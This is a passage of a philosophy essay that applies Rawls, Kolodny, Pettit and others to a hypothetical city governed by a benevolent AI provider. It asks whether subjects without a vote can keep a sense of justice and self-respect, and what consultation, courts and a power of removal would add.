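Rawls argues by comparison, first with utilitarianism, and doesn't claim to prove that his four grounds always outweigh opposing reasons. A rational person would hesitate to live by principles that could sacrifice him for a larger total of welfare. Rawls's principles require less of him, so congruence is more likely under them. *Congruence*, in the lexicon edited by Mandle and Reidy (2015), says more generally that whether it is good for someone to be just depends on what justice requires of him and under what conditions.

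This helps the city. Daniel has a home, an income and a doctor whatever he does, so he would gain little by cheating and lose little by being honest. Fairly weak reasons to be honest might outweigh such small temptations. But people could lose much more by acting justly if the provider itself did wrong. Engineers who refused to divert the river would have no court to protect them and nowhere else to go.

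Rawls also compares the sense of justice to love. People who love somebody risk grief, and sometimes ruin, yet don't regret loving. In a well-ordered society other people are just, so the risks of having a sense of justice come mainly from accidents. Rawls argues that if love is worth its risks in the world as it is, a sense of justice should be worth its smaller risks in a well-ordered society.

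The comparison with love works nearly as well for the city, which is safer and fairer than most places where people have loved one another. The city adds one danger, because a change in the provider could make every just person suffer at once. But people have thought love and decency worthwhile under far more dangerous rulers, so Daniel has good reason to keep his sense of justice. The comparison doesn't show whether he also has reason to support the provider.

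Rawls accepts that some people may have no sufficient reason of this kind. A just society would still make them obey its rules, and he can only say that "their nature is their misfortune". A provider might say the same of subjects who could never be content without a share in government. But the constitution Rawls has in mind would already have given those people an equal vote.

### Whether congruence is needed at all

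The British political philosopher Brian Barry thought Rawls had set himself a pointless task. Chow (2006), in *Congruence, Rationality and Teleology*, quotes Barry's main example. A man decides that a trip around the world would be good for him, then finds that he can't pay for it honestly. Most people in his position would conclude that they must give up something good. According to Barry, Rawls has to tell the man that the trip wouldn't be good for him, because otherwise he would have no motive to refrain from taking it unjustly. Barry found this absurd. He also thought it was unnecessary, because Rawls's three psychological laws already explain how people acquire a desire to act justly, and people who have that desire commonly act on it.

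The charge of absurdity does not apply to Rawls's argument. He says plainly that a just person may lose a great deal, or even die, because of his sense of justice. The man can admit that the trip would have been wonderful. He only has to judge that a life in which he keeps his sense of justice is better for him on the whole than one in which he is willing to steal.

It is harder to show that Rawls needs the congruence argument. Chow defends him by citing Rawls's account of rationality, on which an act is rational if it best serves what a person would most want after informed reflection. If duty had no connection with Daniel's other aims, reflection would give him no reason to rank it above them. But many people never reflect on their duties in this way. The nurse may treat the sickest first throughout her career without asking what she gets out of it, and Barry is right that she has a perfectly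 good sense of justice. Congruence matters for people who, like Daniel, have begun to ask this question, and for parents who wonder whether their children would be better off with fewer scruples.

### Congruence as an answer to cheating

Weithman reads congruence as Rawls's solution to a large-scale Prisoner's Dilemma. Rawls supports this reading when he writes that a person's plan to remain just must be his "best reply" to the similar plans of the people around him.

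Two neighbours who share the upkeep of a roof illustrate how the solution works. Each can do his part or shirk. The numbers represent how well each neighbour does by his own standards.

- If both do their part, each gets 3.
- If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gets 4 and the worker gets 0.
- If both shirk, each gets 1.

Each does better by shirking, whatever the other does. Now suppose that doing one's part alongside a willing neighbour also brings trust and ease worth 2 more. Working beside a worker is then worth 5 and shirking only 4, so each does best to work if the other works. But a man whose neighbour shirks still gets 0 for working and 1 for shirking. Even people for whom justice is a good therefore need assurance that others are just, which is why Rawls assumes that everyone in a well-ordered society has this assurance.

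The provider could also make working the better choice by fining shirkers, much as the fine did in the Brown University experiment. A fine of 2 would be enough even where neighbours distrust each other, because a man whose neighbour shirks would get −1 for shirking too and 0 for working. Congruence would have an advantage if the fines stopped, because neighbours who valued working together would carry on as long as they trusted each other, while those who had feared only the fine would go back to shirking.

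Klosko (2015), in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy*, objects that Weithman overstates this contrast. Weithman presents Rawls as having found an alternative to rule by naked coercion, but existing liberal democracies already offer one, combining citizens' willing support with enforcement. Klosko is right that most societies fall between the extremes, so the use of inspectors and fines doesn't by itself count against the city.

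Neither method can assure the subjects that the provider will be just. They can't fine it, and nothing in Rawls's moral psychology implies that an AI system would enjoy being just to them. Their assurance has to rest on the provider's record or on what engineers can verify about its aims.

### Why Rawls changed the argument

Rawls became dissatisfied with his case for congruence, and Mandle considers this by far the most important source of the changes in Rawls's later work. The problem was that free institutions lead people to different religions and philosophies, and to different views about what makes a life good.

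Freeman argues that this disagreement defeats the Kantian ground. A devout Muslim or Catholic may be scrupulously just and yet think that her highest good is to serve God, and she may not regard being the author of her own moral law as a good at all. The argument's first step, that everybody wants to express a free and self-governing nature, is then false of her. Chow reaches a similar conclusion from Rawls's account of rationality. If what is rational for a person depends on what she wants after reflection, no argument can guarantee that she will want the Kantian good.

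Weithman thinks disagreement about the good undermines the third ground, social union, as well as the fourth. The third ground assumes that people take pleasure in what others freely do with their lives. A strict believer may regard much of it as trivial or even blasphemous, and she won't delight in a society that makes it possible. If Weithman is right, this problem arises in Rawls's society as much as in the city. The provider's critics therefore can't complain simply that its subjects would fail to enjoy a shared public life, since many citizens of a free democracy wouldn't enjoy it either.

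In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls stopped looking for one set of reasons that would move everybody. He hoped instead for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people of different faiths and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. A follower of Kant can still support them as an expression of autonomy, and a believer can support them because her religion teaches that faith must be free.

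### The good of political society

In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a late restatement of his theory, Rawls keeps a more modest version of the claim that a just society is a good for its members. He says citizens have two *moral powers*, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of the good. Political society is good for each of them because they enjoy exercising these powers in it, and because it publicly recognises them as free and equal. It is also good for them jointly, because they can keep democratic institutions reasonably just over a long time only by acting together. Rawls compares their satisfaction in this to the pride of an orchestra, or of both teams after a good match.

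The city's subjects have nearly unlimited room to pursue their own ideas of the good, but they can exercise a sense of justice only on matters like waiting lists and rotas, not on the constitution. Rawls adds that the joint good can be significant even under quite imperfect conditions, so subjects of the consulting provider might take real pride in a reform that began with their objection. Subjects of the silent city could be proud of its institutions only as supporters, because they had no part in shaping them.

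The later theory is stricter than the earlier one about how a society may win support. Rawls rejects the kind of stability that rulers seek when they settle on a sound conception of justice by themselves and then try to get everyone else to accept it, by persuasion or, if necessary, by penalties. A liberal conception must appeal to each citizen's own reason, because political power belongs to the citizens as a body. The consulting provider gives its subjects reasons, but the power it is justifying is its own rather than theirs, so even a persuasive explanation doesn't fully meet this standard.

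Rawls also distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the strength to win. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century accepted toleration in this way, and either side would have ended it once dominant. Rawls thinks a truce can become a consensus over generations, as people come to value what it achieves. The test of a consensus is whether a group still supports fair terms once it is strong enough to break them.

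This test never takes place in the city, because the provider holds all the power and no church or party can become dominant. Generations of religious peace might rest on conviction or merely on everyone's weakness, and the subjects might not know which. In the temporary city, they would find out soon after the handover, when some group first had enough votes to favour its own members.

### Subjects who value obedience

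Rawls's later theory no longer asks everyone to value autonomy, so a subject might come to see justice as part of her good for other reasons, such as religious ones. Agnes, for example, is a nun who has vowed obedience and regards self-will as a danger to her soul. Her faith also teaches that all people are equal before God and that wronging a stranger is a sin. She works at a clinic, takes care to keep its queue fair, and counts this as part of living well.

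Agnes has reached congruence, and what she affirms is justice. Rawls's example of an overlapping consensus includes a religious view, and he insists that supporting principles of justice on religious grounds does not make the support any less moral. Her tradition also limits obedience, since it holds that no superior can oblige her to sin. If the provider ordered her to help divert the river, she would refuse.

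Her cousin Paul believes that God appoints rulers and wants people to obey them in everything. He gladly follows the provider's rules, and his life may be more contented and unified than Daniel's. Obedience is part of his good. But he would help to divert the river if the provider told him to. He has a developed morality of authority, and its fit with his good makes it more durable but doesn't make it a sense of justice. Rawls says that an overlapping consensus is more than a consensus on accepting certain authorities, and Paul accepts only an authority.

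Lena's case is less clear. She has read Plato and concluded that the wisest should govern, as long as they treat everybody fairly. She would stop supporting the provider if it became unjust, so she has a conception of justice, and living by it may well be part of her good. Rawls objects that people who are all free and equal have no reason to accept principles that give some of them fewer basic rights than the rest. This objection is strong against rule by a family but weaker against rule by an AI system, because then all humans equally lack a vote.

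Lena still has to live with neighbours who have thought about the matter just as carefully and want a vote. Rawls holds that it is unreasonable to use political power to impose a philosophy on people who reasonably reject it, even if the philosophy is true. Lena can hold her view of wise government firmly without imposing it on anyone, but the provider enforces an arrangement that her neighbours cannot refuse.

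## Self-respect where everyone is equally subject

Some of Lena's neighbours want a vote because they feel insulted without one. Lena can't see who has insulted them, since nobody in the city has a vote. Rawls takes such insults seriously because he thinks self-respect is perhaps the most important primary good. But *A Theory of Justice* gives two accounts of what supports self-respect, and the city does much better on one than on the other.

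### What self-respect is, and why moral growth depends on it

Rawls defines self-respect as a secure conviction that one's aims are worth pursuing, and confidence in one's ability to pursue them as far as it is in one's power. A baker has it if she thinks good bread is worth getting up at four in the morning for and trusts herself to make it. Without the conviction she would take no pleasure in the work, and without the confidence she would give up. Rawls thinks people who lack self-respect sink into apathy and cynicism.

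Rawls's three psychological laws all start with someone noticing that others support her good. If she thought her good didn't matter, their support would hardly move her. Self-respect also makes people more generous, since those who are confident in their own way of life don't begrudge others their achievements. Envious people would give up something of their own to see others have less. Rawls traces envy mainly to a lack of confidence in one's own worth combined with a sense of powerlessness. The city's subjects are already powerless over their government, so losing their sense of worth as well would make them prone to envy.

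### Associations or equal citizenship

In section 67 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that people come to believe in their aims through plans that draw on their abilities in interesting ways and through the appreciation of people they esteem. Normally each person needs only one association that provides this support. It doesn't matter how good the association is by outside standards, so a mediocre choir can support its members' self-respect as well as a famous one can. The city has plenty of choirs, so by this account its subjects should be able to maintain their self-respect.

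Section 82 is much less favourable. Rawls says there that self-respect in a just society depends on publicly affirming equal basic rights and liberties, which gives everyone the same secure status when they meet to conduct their common affairs. Accepting less than equal liberty would publicly establish a person's inferiority, which he calls "humiliating and destructive of self-esteem".

The passages are easier to reconcile than they look, because section 67 adds that one association is enough as long as citizens respect one another's aims in public life and settle their political claims in ways that support self-esteem. Rawls says the principles of justice maintain this background. The choir therefore supports the self-respect of people who are already equal citizens, and Rawls never claims that it could do so without that equality.

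*Rawlsian Self-Respect* (2012) raises a more serious objection, which is that the two passages describe different attitudes. It argues that people can pursue their aims without recognising that they have equal civil status, and that an equal share of liberty is unlikely to convince them that those aims are valuable. For example, an equal vote won't change the mind of a baker who thinks her bread is worthless. Penny, in *Self-Respect in the Just Society*, defends a Rawlsian account but concedes that many readers find Rawls's discussion fragmented and opaque.

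If the objection is right, the subjects could lose the vote and still believe in what they do. But equal status might protect that belief, even if it can't create it. If the courts refused to hear evidence from bakers, a baker would learn in every dispute that her word counted for less than a butcher's, and she might well begin to doubt herself. Rawls needs the claim that *inferior* status damages self-respect, which is more plausible than the claim that equal status makes people value their aims.

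### Whether equal powerlessness humiliates anyone

People ruled by an AI system do not obviously have a lower status than anybody else. A woman in a town where only men vote meets men all day whom the law ranks above her, but if an AI system ruled the town by itself, she would meet nobody whom the law ranked above her.

Rawls's argument in section 82 doesn't cover the case where everyone is equally subject. He wants status to depend on liberties rather than wealth, because not everyone can be richer than most people, so anyone who gains status through wealth lowers someone else's. Liberties avoid this problem because everyone can have the same ones. But people are also equal with respect to a liberty when nobody has it. The argument therefore supports giving everyone the same political rights, but it doesn't show that these should include a vote. For that, Rawls has to rely on other reasons,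 such as people's interest in controlling the rules they live under.

People can still be insulted when none of them is ranked below another. Suppose a mother collects the wages of her three grown-up sons and gives each the same pocket money. She treats them equally, but as unable to manage money. The city's subjects may be in the same position, depending on why the provider keeps its power. If it tells them that no human being can be trusted with public decisions, it insults them all equally.

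The provider might instead tell them that it calculates better, which is no more insulting than being worse at arithmetic than a calculator. But it could do the calculations and still let its subjects choose between the resulting plans, so it is hard to explain why they may not choose without implying something about their judgement. The temporary provider can explain that they are still learning, which should hurt less as the end of its rule approaches. The silent provider gives no explanation, so its subjects can imagine the reason they fear most.

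People who are equally powerless may also come to see themselves as unequal in status. Rawls expects equal citizenship to satisfy the need for status, so that nobody looks for further political ways to secure it. Subjects without equal citizenship may seek status in the provider's esteem. If the consulting provider names the people whose objections changed its decisions, being named will become a distinction, and some families will be named more often than others. The provider could avoid this by publishing the objections without names, but then nobody could take public credit for a good one.

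### Inferiority to persons and domination by any agent

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the American philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people have a basic claim against being set beneath other natural persons in a hierarchy. Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains that such a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or "regard", meaning favourable treatment such as respect and courtesy. Many inequalities are harmless because something *tempers* them. For example, a driving examiner has power over a learner, but only for forty minutes and only about driving.

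A family that ruled the city would have power over nearly everything, for life, and nobody could escape it. Kolodny thinks even a state's power can be tempered, for instance if officials have no more discretion than their offices require, answer to citizens, and give everyone an equal opportunity to influence them. He leaves open whether a state needs all of these, including equal influence. But the family would have unlimited discretion and answer to nobody, so it would make its subjects inferiors even if it were always polite.

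An AI system that ruled alone would not be anyone's social superior, because it isn't a natural person. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, draw this conclusion about the automated systems that governments use to issue traffic fines or decide on bail. They cite Kolodny's view that a procedure can treat people as equals by giving none of them any influence, as a lottery for military service does. Kolodny also observed that laws inherited from the dead have an advantage over new ones, since the dead can't be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think machines can't be either.

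Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, objects to *domination* rather than inferiority, and compares the two in *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026). One agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in the other's important choices, whether or not it ever does. His example is an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out at election time but lets her speak. She has latitude but isn't free, because she depends on the employer's permission.

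Pettit holds that a dominating agent need not be human. He defines an agent as any system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He has states and companies in mind, but an AI system able to run a city plainly qualifies. Sparks and Jayaram deny that automated systems dominate anyone, arguing that such systems have no will. However, they are defending systems that apply rules under democratic control, and they exempt a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will from part of their argument. Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, goes further than Pettit and argues that some apparently innocent AI systems already dominate citizens, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on them.

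The two theories therefore agree about the family but disagree about the AI ruler. They also disagree about the mixed case, where somebody secretly keeps the means to retrain the system. Pettit reads Kolodny as holding that the people involved have to recognize subordination in some way, for example when the weaker party submits. But a person can be dominated without noticing it, as long as the dominating agent knows of its own power.

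| Who rules | Are subjects beneath another person? | Does anyone dominate them? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system by itself | No | Yes, the system does |
| A family or company board, openly | Yes | Yes, the family or board does |
| A person who secretly controls the AI system | Perhaps not until they find out | Yes, from the start |

Subjects of the secret controller would have special reason to feel humiliated when they found out, because they would have spent years believing that no human being stood above them when one did.

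### What domination does to self-respect

Pettit's argument shows that subjects of an AI ruler are unfree, but not that they lack self-respect, because he allows that people may be dominated without knowing it or minding. His test for freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Subjects of an AI ruler can do this with every human they meet. They can't do it with the AI, because they depend on its good will, but the test may not apply to an AI, and few of them will compare themselves with it.

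In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) considers whether domination by a friendly super-intelligent AI would be so bad, using God as a comparison. Many believers think they live under a power that nobody can vote out or sue, yet their faith often strengthens their sense of worth. It does so by teaching that God made them for a purpose and cares about what they do with their lives. An AI ruler has no such standing, because people built it and could have built one that obeyed them.

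Pettit has a further test that shows what the subjects lack. Suppose a democratic government decides to build a prison behind a woman's house. If she shares equally in an adequate system of popular control, she can call the decision tough luck, because she has reason to think the system, working properly, would have produced it even if no official had been hostile to her. A subject who loses his tram line can tell himself that the provider meant well, but because he has no share in controlling the provider, he has to interpret the decision by guessing at its attitude to him. That is much less comfortable for someone already inclined to doubt his own importance.

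It is also uncertain whether Kolodny can limit the claim against inferiority to relations between natural persons. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, complains that Kolodny identifies the interest behind the claim to have one's life go better, but not the interest behind the claim against inferiority. One candidate is people's interest in their agency and their chance to flourish, which hierarchy harms. If that harm is what makes hierarchy bad, we would have to find out whether living under an AI system does the same harm, and we couldn't rule it out just because the system isn't a person. Wilson thinks that relations of equality have value beyond the absence of superiors, and suggests that sharing power may be an important part of them. If so, the AI's subjects are equals, but their relations lack an important part of equality because they have little power to share.

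None of this makes the AI's rule as humiliating as a family's. But a defender of the family may want to dismiss every complaint about its rule as envy. Rawls replies that resentment differs from envy because it rests on a claim to have been wronged, and that we can check whether the claim is sincere. A woman who objects to the family's power is probably not just envious if she would also object to her own cousin having it. The evidence is stronger if the change she wants would cost her money.

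### Confidence when the provider does everything better

The other half of self-respect, confidence in one's abilities, faces a different threat, because the provider may be much better than its subjects at medicine, engineering, teaching and law.

Rawls's definition partly protects the subjects' self-respect, because it concerns a person's ability to fulfil her own intentions. The baker intends to make good bread, not the best bread anyone could make, and she can still do that. Rawls also says that people feel shame only at lacking the qualities their plans require. People who never wanted to be musicians are not ashamed of having no musical ability.

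But some people's plans include being needed. A doctor who wants her patients to get well can welcome a better doctor, but if she wants to be the person who makes them well, the provider has defeated her plan. Most doctors probably want both. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about working with Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Some enjoyed taking on a wider range of work. One, who had programmed for 25 years, described the change as the end of an era, because feeling competent at programming had been central to the satisfaction of the job. Since these people work for the company that builds the system, we can't infer from their accounts how common either reaction is elsewhere.

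The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (2025), Taly Reich and Jacob Teeny found that people became more confident in their own creativity after seeing creative work attributed to AI rather than to a person, probably because they thought of AI as a weak competitor. People under AI rule who had watched the provider excel for thirty years could not reassure themselves this way.

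In *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), Suqing Wu and colleagues report four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did a task such as drafting an email, some with AI and some without, and then did a different task alone. Those who used AI did better work on the first task. Afterwards, they reported about 11 per cent less interest in the work and 20 per cent more boredom than before, though they also felt more in control once they were working alone.

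People may also keep their confidence by mistaking the AI's skill for their own. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) let 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from an American law school entrance test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People would lose this kind of confidence if the AI were no longer there to help them.

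All these experiments were short and measured creative confidence, boredom and self-assessment, not whether people thought their aims worth pursuing. They show that a capable machine can change how people feel about their work, but not that it destroys self-respect. Nobody has tested people who grew up with a machine that outdid them at everything.

### Chess, running and care

People have long taken pride in things that machines do better. Runners are proud to finish their first marathon even though cars are faster than any runner. This has been harder for players of the board game Go. Lee Sedol, one of the game's greatest players, lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player, there would be an entity he could not defeat. But most professionals carried on, and many improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues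 (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that their decisions became better and more original after superhuman programs appeared.

Lee and his colleagues faced the same machines, so the difference between them was partly due to what each of them wanted. People in the city will suffer if they need to be the best there is, but not if they want to play well against other people. Rawls remarks that the absolute level of achievement is irrelevant, which suggests that the second attitude is the normal one.

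Caring for others would still be worthwhile for another reason, which is that it often matters who does it. If a man wants his daughter to visit him in hospital, a visit from a machine with a gentler manner would not be better, because he wants her to come. Much of what people do for their friends and families is like this, so they would still have plenty to do that only they could do, even if a provider cooked, nursed and taught better than anyone.

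Political judgement fits neither pattern well. Runners compete in races that exclude cars, but the city has no separate government for humans. A father values his daughter's visit because she is the one visiting, but people care whether a budget is fair as well as who made it, and the provider may be better at making it fair. A subject who has compared his opinions with the provider's for thirty years, and has nearly always turned out to be wrong, has good reason to trust its judgement over his own.

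He could still think his life worthwhile and be a confident baker, father and singer. But a sense of justice has to be normally effective, which requires some trust in one's own judgement of what is just. If the provider ordered the river diverted from the farming town, he might think the order wrong and then conclude that he must have missed something, as he had so often before. Vallor worried that people lose moral skill when they stop practising it, but this man might still have the skill and no longer trust himself to use it.

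A benevolent provider could do something about this by publishing its mistakes along with its successes and recording which mistakes a subject noticed first. It could also separate questions of fact, on which it is nearly always right, from questions about how to share a loss, on which its skill in hydrology gives it no special authority. Its subjects would then have reason to defer to it about the groundwater while still trusting their own judgment about how to share losses among the farmers.

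## Consultation, temporary rule and the demand for accountability

A provider that publishes its mistakes invites its subjects to judge it, but they still can't make it correct anything. *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1999) describes two kinds of society that treat their members fairly well without giving them an equal vote. The silent city closely resembles one of them, and the consulting city is similar to the other.

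### Two kinds of society without an equal vote

The book is about foreign policy. Rawls sorts societies into five types to decide which ones a liberal democracy should accept as equals. He would accept liberal peoples and what he calls *decent* peoples. Outlaw states refuse to follow reasonable rules of international conduct, and burdened societies live in conditions that make good institutions very hard to establish. The fifth type, *benevolent absolutism*, respects most human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions.

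His short list of human rights includes life, with the means of subsistence and security; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; some liberty of conscience; personal property; and the similar treatment of similar cases. The silent city goes well beyond this list, so it is a generous benevolent absolutism.

A *decent hierarchical society* has what Rawls calls a consultation hierarchy. Everyone belongs to a group, which is represented by a body that includes some of the group's members. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh what each body tells them. Members may dissent, and officials owe them a conscientious reply. A dissenter who finds the reply unsatisfactory may protest again if she explains why, and officials then owe her a fuller reply. Officials can't refuse to listen on the grounds that she is incompetent, because that would make the regime paternalistic.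 Judges and officials must also sincerely and reasonably believe that the law follows a *common good idea of justice*, which takes account of everyone's fundamental interests, and they must be willing to defend the law in public.

His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Only Muslims may hold its highest offices, but people of other religions worship without fear and can command troops. Dissent there has led to important reforms in women's rights, after the judges agreed that the existing rules didn't fit the country's own idea of justice. The table compares Kazanistan with the three versions of the city.

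| | Kazanistan | Silent city | Consulting city | Temporary city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for decisions | Officials must give them | None | The provider gives them by choice | The provider gives them by choice |
| Reply to dissent | A duty | None | Frequent but optional | Frequent but optional |
| Courts | Judges must explain and justify the rulers' decisions when asked | They hear no cases against the provider | They hear no cases against the provider | They hear no cases against the provider before the handover |
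| Leaving | A right, with help from the state | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Highest office | Open to Muslims only | Closed to all subjects | Closed to all subjects | Open after the handover |
| Removing the ruler | Rawls describes no way to do it | No way to do it | No way to do it | The provider promises to leave on a fixed date |

The consulting city falls short of Rawls's standard of decency mainly because its provider has no obligation to reply to anyone. The provider could remedy much of this by binding itself to a procedure. Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, argues more generally that a benevolent absolutism could become well-ordered, in the loose sense Rawls uses for international affairs, by setting up a consultation hierarchy. Huseby infers that because it can do this, it must at some level be unwilling. He thinks Rawls's theory leaves such societies in an odd position,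 because outsiders have no reason to assist them but are not permitted to pressure them. He proposes including a political role among the human rights, which would mean that a provider that never replies violates them, however well it runs the clinics.

Under AI rule, the city is fairer than Kazanistan in one respect, because no human being is excluded from high office for his religion. But Kazanistan's rulers are human beings who belong to the people they govern, so a subject there can at least imagine changing places with them.

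### What moral life these societies allow

Rawls describes the members of a decent society as rational, responsible and capable of moral learning. They know right from wrong as their society understands it. They also see their legal duties as part of a shared idea of justice rather than as orders backed by force.

Most of this belongs to the morality of association, since Rawls describes people who do their part as members of groups. But the dissenters in Kazanistan went further by holding the authorities to a public standard and winning, as people with a morality of principles might do. Rawls doesn't apply his three stages to Kazanistan, and he says its members don't count as free and equal citizens. Huseby points out that decent societies don't meet Rawls's stricter definition of a well-ordered society, which he uses for liberal democracies and which requires citizens to have a normally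 effective sense of justice.

A defender of the consulting provider can therefore cite Rawls as believing that people without an equal vote may have a serious moral life, but not as having shown that consultation produces one. Rawls calls his remarks conceptual. He asks whether we can imagine such a society and whether we should tolerate it if it existed, and he assumes moral learning as part of the description.

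*Benevolent absolutism* (2014), an entry in the lexicon edited by Mandle and Reidy, is bleaker about the members of such a society. It argues that even if principles of justice shaped their society, they couldn't voluntarily affirm those principles, because they have no say in political decisions. This seems too strong. The nurse in the city affirms that clinics should treat the sickest first, although nobody asked her before adopting the rule, and most citizens of democracies affirm constitutions that other people wrote. The entry is more convincing in arguing that cooperation requires people to exchange reasons as well as benefits. Nobody in the silent city exchanges reasons with the provider, so its rule, however kind, remains an exercise of power. The consulting provider does exchange reasons with people, but it can stop whenever it chooses.

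People can still have some moral duties under silent rule. Huseby suggests that the law of a benevolent absolutism may create real moral obligations where it protects people's rights or keeps society stable, though perhaps too few to make the system decent. For example, a subject of the silent city who drives carefully past a school fulfils a duty to the children, regardless of who set the speed limit.

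### Dissent that has to pass through the hierarchy

Other liberals have strongly opposed Rawls's account of decent societies. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, objects that a decent society may make people express dissent through the arrangement they dispute. Women who reject their subordinate position might have to ask male heads of households or religious leaders to speak for them.

Subjects of the consulting provider can all write to it directly, without such intermediaries. This is an advantage for complaints about tram lines. A complaint about the provider's own position raises the difficulty Tan describes, because the provider would have to decide whether its own power was justified. It might decide honestly, and even correctly, but a subject who lost the argument would have no one else to appeal to.

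Tan also considers a hierarchical society in which everyone seems content and nobody dissents. He thinks outsiders could reasonably suspect that it was a "successfully" tyrannical society, one that had stunted its members' objections through indoctrination. That suspicion would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove tyranny. Investigators in the city might begin by comparing what people argue about with what they don't. If subjects quarrelled loudly over rents and timetables but nobody had ever proposed a vote, contentment alone would be a poor explanation, because they might never have asked for a vote if they didn't expect to get one.

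Other critics attack the arrangement as a whole. Neufeld (2013), in *Liberal Foreign Policy and the Ideal of Fair Social Cooperation*, argues that the institutions of decent hierarchical societies can't be fair systems of cooperation, so democracies may offer these societies economic incentives to liberalise. Tan adds that liberals at home tolerate religions and philosophies they reject, but not political systems that deny people equal liberty, so he sees no reason to tolerate such systems abroad. Maffettone, in *Toleration, decency and self-determination in The Law of Peoples*, answers the charge that Rawls approves of oppression by distinguishing the use of state power to curtail differences from its use to oppress people.

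Most of this dispute concerns how democracies should treat other countries. Whether a society deserves diplomatic recognition or criticism doesn't settle whether its members can develop a sense of justice, since even a society that deserves criticism might produce admirable reformers. Neufeld's objection matters more here, because the third law requires just institutions. If consultation alone can't make cooperation fair, a provider that merely consults its subjects can't claim that the law, as Rawls states it, applies to them.

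### What rulers learn by consulting

Rulers may consult people for reasons that have little to do with justice. Rawls remarks in a footnote that consultation in Islamic political institutions was often meant to secure the subjects' loyalty to the Caliph, or sometimes to show him how strong the opposition was. The consulting provider's invitation to object could serve both purposes. A subject who has taken part may feel committed to the result, and the provider gets a list of its critics. A benevolent provider wouldn't use the list against them, but its successors might.

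AI companies already consult people without giving them power over the decisions. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, and compared their preferences with its published rules. It found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the rules, it changed some and kept others. OpenAI learned which rules were unpopular or unclear, but it chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on. Participants whose preferences were rejected had no procedure for forcing a change, although unlike the city's subjects they could use another company's model.

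The form of consultation also matters. An AI provider could hold a million private conversations in an evening and know better than any parliament what each subject wanted, but the subjects would learn nothing about one another. Two hundred people who all thought the drought plan unfair to tenants might each think they were the only one. Kazanistan consults groups, whose representatives meet in assemblies where they can hear one another's objections. Rawls mentions a view, similar to Hegel's, that people who speak for a group consider the wider interests of political life, while individual voters tend to retreat into their private economic concerns. Whether or not this is true of voters, it gives the provider a reason to consult the harbour cooperative as a body as well as each of its members. The members would have to agree on what to say, and would find out in the process who was willing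 to give something up for the others, which is the kind of evidence Rawls's second law requires.

### Which additions would help

The consulting provider already gives reasons, which mainly help the process described by Rawls's third law. People can respond to the justice of an institution only if they can tell what principles it follows. Reasons given by choice show them this nearly as well as reasons given by duty, but a provider with no duty to explain can stay silent when an explanation would be embarrassing.

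A duty to reply would do more to meet the second law's condition. Suppose the provider published a rule that it must reply within thirty days to any objection with fifty signatures, and that the signatories could demand one further reply. Subjects could then count how often its replies were late or evasive. If it kept to the rule when the question was awkward, that would be evidence of its good will, and by replying it would treat the objectors as people to whom it owed something.

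Rawls's ban on dismissing dissenters as incompetent is harder for an AI ruler to respect. Kazanistan's officials are no cleverer than its dissenters, so if they claimed that their critics couldn't understand the policy, they would probably be making excuses. The provider might make the same claim truthfully, if some of its reasoning were incomprehensible in Rost's sense. By Rawls's test it would still be running a paternalistic regime in those matters, because its subjects would get no answer they could assess. It could avoid this by choosing, where possible, a slightly worse plan that it could explain. For example, a groundwater scheme that saved 5 per cent less water might be worth choosing if engineers among the subjects could check it.

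*Independent courts* with authority to hear cases against the provider would also help the third law operate. Suppose the provider cut incomes by a third during a drought everywhere except the hill district. A tenant from the harbour could sue, and the judges, who are subjects themselves, could rule that the exemption broke the provider's published principles. People would see the same rule applied to the weakest and strongest parties in the city. The courts could also protect the first law, which works through families, if a future provider tried to take over raising children.

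The judges couldn't enforce their ruling, but courts sometimes achieve a good deal without force. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, senior British judges may declare that a statute is incompatible with human rights, though they can't strike it down. Parliament has usually changed the law afterwards. But unlike the provider, members of Parliament have to face voters who have read about the case. If the provider obeyed the courts, that would be strong evidence of its character, but it would do little to protect people if that character changed.

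Rawls includes a right to emigrate in his description of a decent society, and he wants the state to help people use it, especially since the state may not give all religions equal freedom. He answers the objection that the right is pointless if no other country will admit them by comparing it with the right to marry, which also depends on somebody else's consent. Being free to leave would help the second law a little, because people who could go but stay and do their share show their neighbours that they are willing. The effect would be small because most people stay where their friends and language are. The right could also make reform less likely. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality can easily leave, an organisation may lose those who would have complained most effectively. If a city's keenest democrats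 all emigrated, there would be less protest, and the remaining subjects would have fewer people to learn from.

A *power of removal* would make the provider accountable, so the case would no longer be the one described. It would support all the responses that Rawls expects from people who trust an institution. Subjects could regard the guaranteed income as something they maintained for one another, and a provider they had kept in office would have their trust in a sense that a ruler they could not remove never could. To satisfy Rawls's own principles, they would need to hold this power equally. If only a council of twelve rich families could dismiss the AI system, it would be accountable to those families alone.

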